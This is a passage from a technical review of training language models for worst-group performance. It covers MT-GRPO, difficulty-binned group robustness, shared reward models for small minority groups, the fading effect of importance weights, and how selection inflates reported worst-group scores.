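where $J_k$ is the reward on task $k$ and $I_k$ is the task's recent improvement in the GRPO objective. Tasks with low scores gain weight. A large $\lambda$ brings the method close to strict worst-task training, while a small one favours tasks that are improving slowly.

Prompts whose answers all earn the same reward give no training signal, so they can undo these weights. If 80% of one task's prompts and 40% of another's are like this, sampling both tasks equally leaves the first with only a quarter of the useful prompts. MT-GRPO draws extra prompts from tasks with many such prompts until the useful ones match the intended weights. *Chem-R* (2025), a chemistry model, takes the simpler approach of measuring each task's accuracy before reinforcement learning and then sampling weak tasks more often.

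Ramesh, Ji and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on the three puzzle types. MT-GRPO's worst-task accuracy was at least six points higher than any competing method's, and its average accuracy was also higher. A method that gives up some average reward to improve the worst task can't beat the best possible average, so the ordinary runs must not have reached it. Some of their shortfall came from slow learning rather than a conflict between tasks.

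The trade-off reappeared with nine tasks. At $\lambda=1.2$, the lowest task accuracy was 46.3%, about 16 points above GRPO and six above DAPO, the GRPO variant that drops prompts with no signal, but the average accuracy was lower than with smaller values of $\lambda$. Each task had 200 test puzzles, so a score near 46% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. This makes the gain over GRPO convincing and the gain over DAPO less so.

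When a larger model with seven billion parameters was trained on maths, pattern puzzles and science questions, its lowest accuracy was 12.6 points above DAPO's 25.0%. A program can check the answers to all these tasks, and Ramesh, Ji and colleagues leave other kinds of reward to future work.

### Groups without labels

Many logs don't record a user's language or dialect, and the prompts may not be sorted by topic. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) avoid the need for labels by grouping prompts by difficulty while training on fresh outputs. For each maths problem, they track how often at least one of the model's sampled answers has recently been correct. They sort the problems into ten bins by this rate and move a problem only when its rate crosses a boundary by a clear margin, so that random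 variation doesn't keep moving it back and forth.

One of their methods multiplies the updates from each bin by a weight that rises exponentially with the bin's recent average loss. Another leaves the weights alone and changes the number of sampled answers per problem, keeping the average at four. If the noise in a problem's gradient is $v_b/n_b$, where $n_b$ is the number of answers per problem in bin $b$, the total noise is smallest when

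$$n_b\propto\sqrt{v_b}.$$

With two equally large bins and $v_b$ values of 4 and 1, the best allocation is about 5.3 and 2.7 answers.

The table shows the percentage of test problems that Qwen3 base models solved at least once in eight attempts.

| Model size | GRPO | Reweighted prompts | Reallocated samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.7 | 55.7 | 56.1 |
| 4 billion | 56.3 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
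| 8 billion | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.8 |

The gains of five to seven points are consistent across model sizes, though each figure comes from a run's best checkpoint. They are averages over all the test problems, so they don't show whether the worst-off group improved. In a smaller experiment on MATH, the lowest group accuracy was 33.9% with GRPO, 37.7% with ordinary worst-group training on fixed groups, and 39.6% with Panaganti and colleagues' weights.

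The reweighting may not follow the worst-group objective closely. Its loss is built from GRPO's scores, which sum to zero for each prompt. Easy and hard prompts therefore have the same loss, apart from the KL penalty, until the policy moves away from the one that generated the answers. In the main experiment, the weights favoured problems the model was beginning to solve rather than settling on the hardest bin. The results are therefore better evidence that developers should distribute training effort unevenly than that averaging had held back the hardest problems. For the smallest model, about 45% of the problems were still in the lowest bin at the end of the run.

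Difficulty bins also can't replace every kind of label. Welsh letters and legal letters might fall into the same bin for different reasons, and the bin's average could rise even if only the legal letters improved. The writing assistant's developers would have to sample and score new drafts before forming the bins, because their log has only one draft for most prompts.

### When the worst-off group is small

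Worst-group training depends most on the reward estimate for the group with the lowest reward, and that estimate is poor if the group is also rare. The SharedRep-RLHF study by Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz measures how much this matters, using logged comparisons and new training runs. Its baseline, MaxMin-RLHF, trains a separate reward model for each group, while SharedRep-RLHF trains a common layer on comparisons from all groups and adds a small separate part for each one.

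The table gives the minority's average score with each method.

| Minority share | Film reviews, separate | Film reviews, shared | Maths, separate | Maths, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

With true rewards instead of estimates, the minority scored about 0.81 on film reviews and 0.41 on maths. The objective was the same in every case, so the remaining shortfall came mainly from the reward models. The common layer removed nearly half of that shortfall on film reviews with a 1% minority.

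In theory, a reward model's error bound shrinks with the square root of the number of records it learns from. A separate model for a 1% minority learns only from that group's records, so its bound is ten times larger than that of a shared model trained on the whole dataset, if everything else is equal. The theory assumes that both groups' rewards depend on a few common traits. In the film-review test, both groups liked concise text. In the maths test, the minority wanted long explanations and the majority wanted short ones, and they shared only a modest preference for correct answers.

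This may be why sharing lowered the minority's maths score once the minority was large enough to train its own reward model. But a shortage of minority records can't explain why the shared model's score also fell as the minority's share rose from 10% to 20%.

### When the weights lose their effect

A large network may make much the same predictions whatever weights developers give its training examples. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a classifier to tell cats from dogs and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. The weights strongly affected its predictions at first, but their effect had disappeared after 1,000 passes through the data. Models trained with different weights agreed on 82% of test images on average, compared with 78% for models that differed only in their random starting point. The effect of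 the weights also faded when Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases.

A classifier that gets every training example right no longer has to do worse on one group to do better on another. It can keep lowering the loss by becoming more confident, and for simple linear models the examples' positions determine the final boundary, whatever their weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) analyse this behaviour formally in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. In Kallus's similar result, weights don't matter if one policy is best for every prompt. Here the model only needs to fit every training example, which it may do by memorising the rare ones.

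In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) found the same problem in supervised worst-group training, and a remedy for it. They trained models to tell waterbirds from landbirds and blond hair from dark hair, and to decide whether one sentence contradicts another. The smallest groups, such as waterbirds photographed on land, made up about 1% of the data. The table shows the lowest group accuracy on new examples, in percent.

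| Task | Full fit, average loss | Full fit, worst-group loss | Stopped early, average loss | Stopped early, worst-group loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 60.0 | 76.9 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| Hair colour | 41.1 | 41.1 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| Sentences | 65.7 | 66.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

When models were trained until they fit the data fully, every group had a training accuracy of at least 99%, and the worst-group objective helped only on the bird photographs. When training stopped early, that objective raised the lowest group accuracy by 12 to 79 points and lowered average accuracy by less than three points. Stopping early did not help models trained on average loss, because they then lost accuracy on the small groups. A strong penalty on large parameters had an effect similar to early stopping on the image tasks, but not on the sentence task.

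*Contextures* (2025) concludes that reweighting, including worst-group training, can't improve on average-loss training because the two methods produce models that are too similar. Sagawa and colleagues' early-stopped models were very different, so this conclusion can't apply to training that stops before the model fits all the data. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) gives a mathematical model of the early phase of training, when the weights have an effect.

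There is less evidence from recent language models. *STaR-DRO* (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with extra weight on groups that stayed hard. Raising weight decay, which keeps the parameters small, from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered held-out loss for every group compared and narrowed the spread between groups. This supports combining group weights with stronger regularisation, but comparing two decay settings doesn't measure how much the group weights themselves help.

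Fine-tuning usually makes only a few passes through the data, so the example weights will often still matter when it ends. The risk of overfitting is greater for a small group in a log. In the earlier log with groups A and B, the hard group had 10 successful drafts and the other had 540. For the hard group to supply half of the training signal, each of its drafts would need 54 times the weight of a draft from the other group, and a large model could memorize all 10. Training on freshly sampled outputs avoids repeating the same few, though it can still overfit the prompts.

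### Groups that cannot catch up

A group can have the lowest reward because no policy could do better on it. If the example with two styles had a third group whose reward was 0.1 under either style, the lowest group reward would be 0.1 for every policy. The worst-group objective would then give no reason to choose one style over the other.

The multiplicative weights make this worse. If the groups start with equal weights and $\eta=1$, the third group has more than 99% of the weight after 10 rounds. Gradient steps for the other two groups then shrink to almost nothing, even though those are the only groups that training could help.

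Noisy feedback has a similar effect. If users in one group choose opposite answers to the same prompt equally often, the group's average DPO loss can't fall below $\log 2$, about 0.69. Worst-group training keeps adding weight to that group after the others have reached much lower losses.

MT-GRPO's improvement term was meant to stop the weights from collapsing onto one task, but it would not protect against an unsolvable task, which has a low reward and never improves, and so scores badly on both reward and improvement. The method's limit on repeated sampling would at least stop it from searching endlessly for useful prompts. Panaganti and colleagues cap the weights and reserve a small amount of weight for every bin, and Ramesh, Hu and colleagues suggest a compromise between training for the worst group and training for the average.

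Using each group's shortfall would address the cause more directly. In the example, the third group's shortfall is always zero, because 0.1 is the best it can get, so the group would soon lose its weight. As before, that best value is hard to estimate for a small group.

### Why the lowest score misleads

Even if a model does well on all groups, its lowest group score on a test will usually be below that group's true accuracy. Suppose ten groups all have a true accuracy of 70% and the developers test each on 200 prompts. The standard error is about 3.2 points, and the lowest of the ten scores will be about 65% on average. If the developers then compare five equally good models on separate test samples and keep the one with the highest worst-group score, that score will be about two points higher than a typical model's, which they could easily report as a gain.

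Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, measured this problem in a different setting, where developers change a model's instructions but not its parameters. The statistical argument applies equally to a choice between fine-tuned models. In a test on toxic comments about eight identity groups, the best of 36 instructions raised the lowest group accuracy by 1.9 percentage points. By chance alone, the best of 36 would have gained 2.7 points on average.

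To estimate that chance gain, Marchenko and Somov drew 4,000 samples from the test examples, with replacement. For each sample, they calculated how much every instruction improved the lowest group accuracy and subtracted the improvement originally observed. The largest remaining difference shows how good the best instruction can look when none is better than the original. Taking the minimum over groups made this chance gain about three times as large as for accuracy on the whole test.

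The lowest score can also understate a gain in the group that started out worst. One instruction raised accuracy in Amharic, initially the worst of six languages, by 6.1 points. German then had the lowest accuracy, so the lowest score rose by only 2.4 points, which was not statistically significant.

The number of groups also matters. On a test of whether sentences contradict each other, 17 of 22 instructions gave significant gains when Marchenko and Somov treated all the examples as one group. When they divided the same examples at random into ten groups, none of the instructions did. The instructions had the same effects, but each group's score was calculated from a tenth of the data.

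They recommend reporting the lowest group score together with the score of the group that was worst at the start. A report should also give the number of candidates compared, the gain expected by chance, the number of groups, and how often the same group stays lowest when the test examples are resampled. Accuracy on the whole test shows whether there was any overall improvement, and random groups of the same size show how much dividing the test changes the result. If possible, the developers should repeat the test on another model, since none of the four significant gains on initially worst groups carried over to either of two other models.

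The group that scores worst at first may do so by chance, in which case its score will tend to rise on a retest. In Marchenko and Somov's data, this effect accounted for less than a twentieth of the significant gains, but their groups each had hundreds of test examples. If the writing assistant's developers had only 30 Welsh letters to test, a score near 50% would have a standard error of about nine percentage points. They would do better to name Welsh as the group of interest in advance and collect more letters before comparing training methods.
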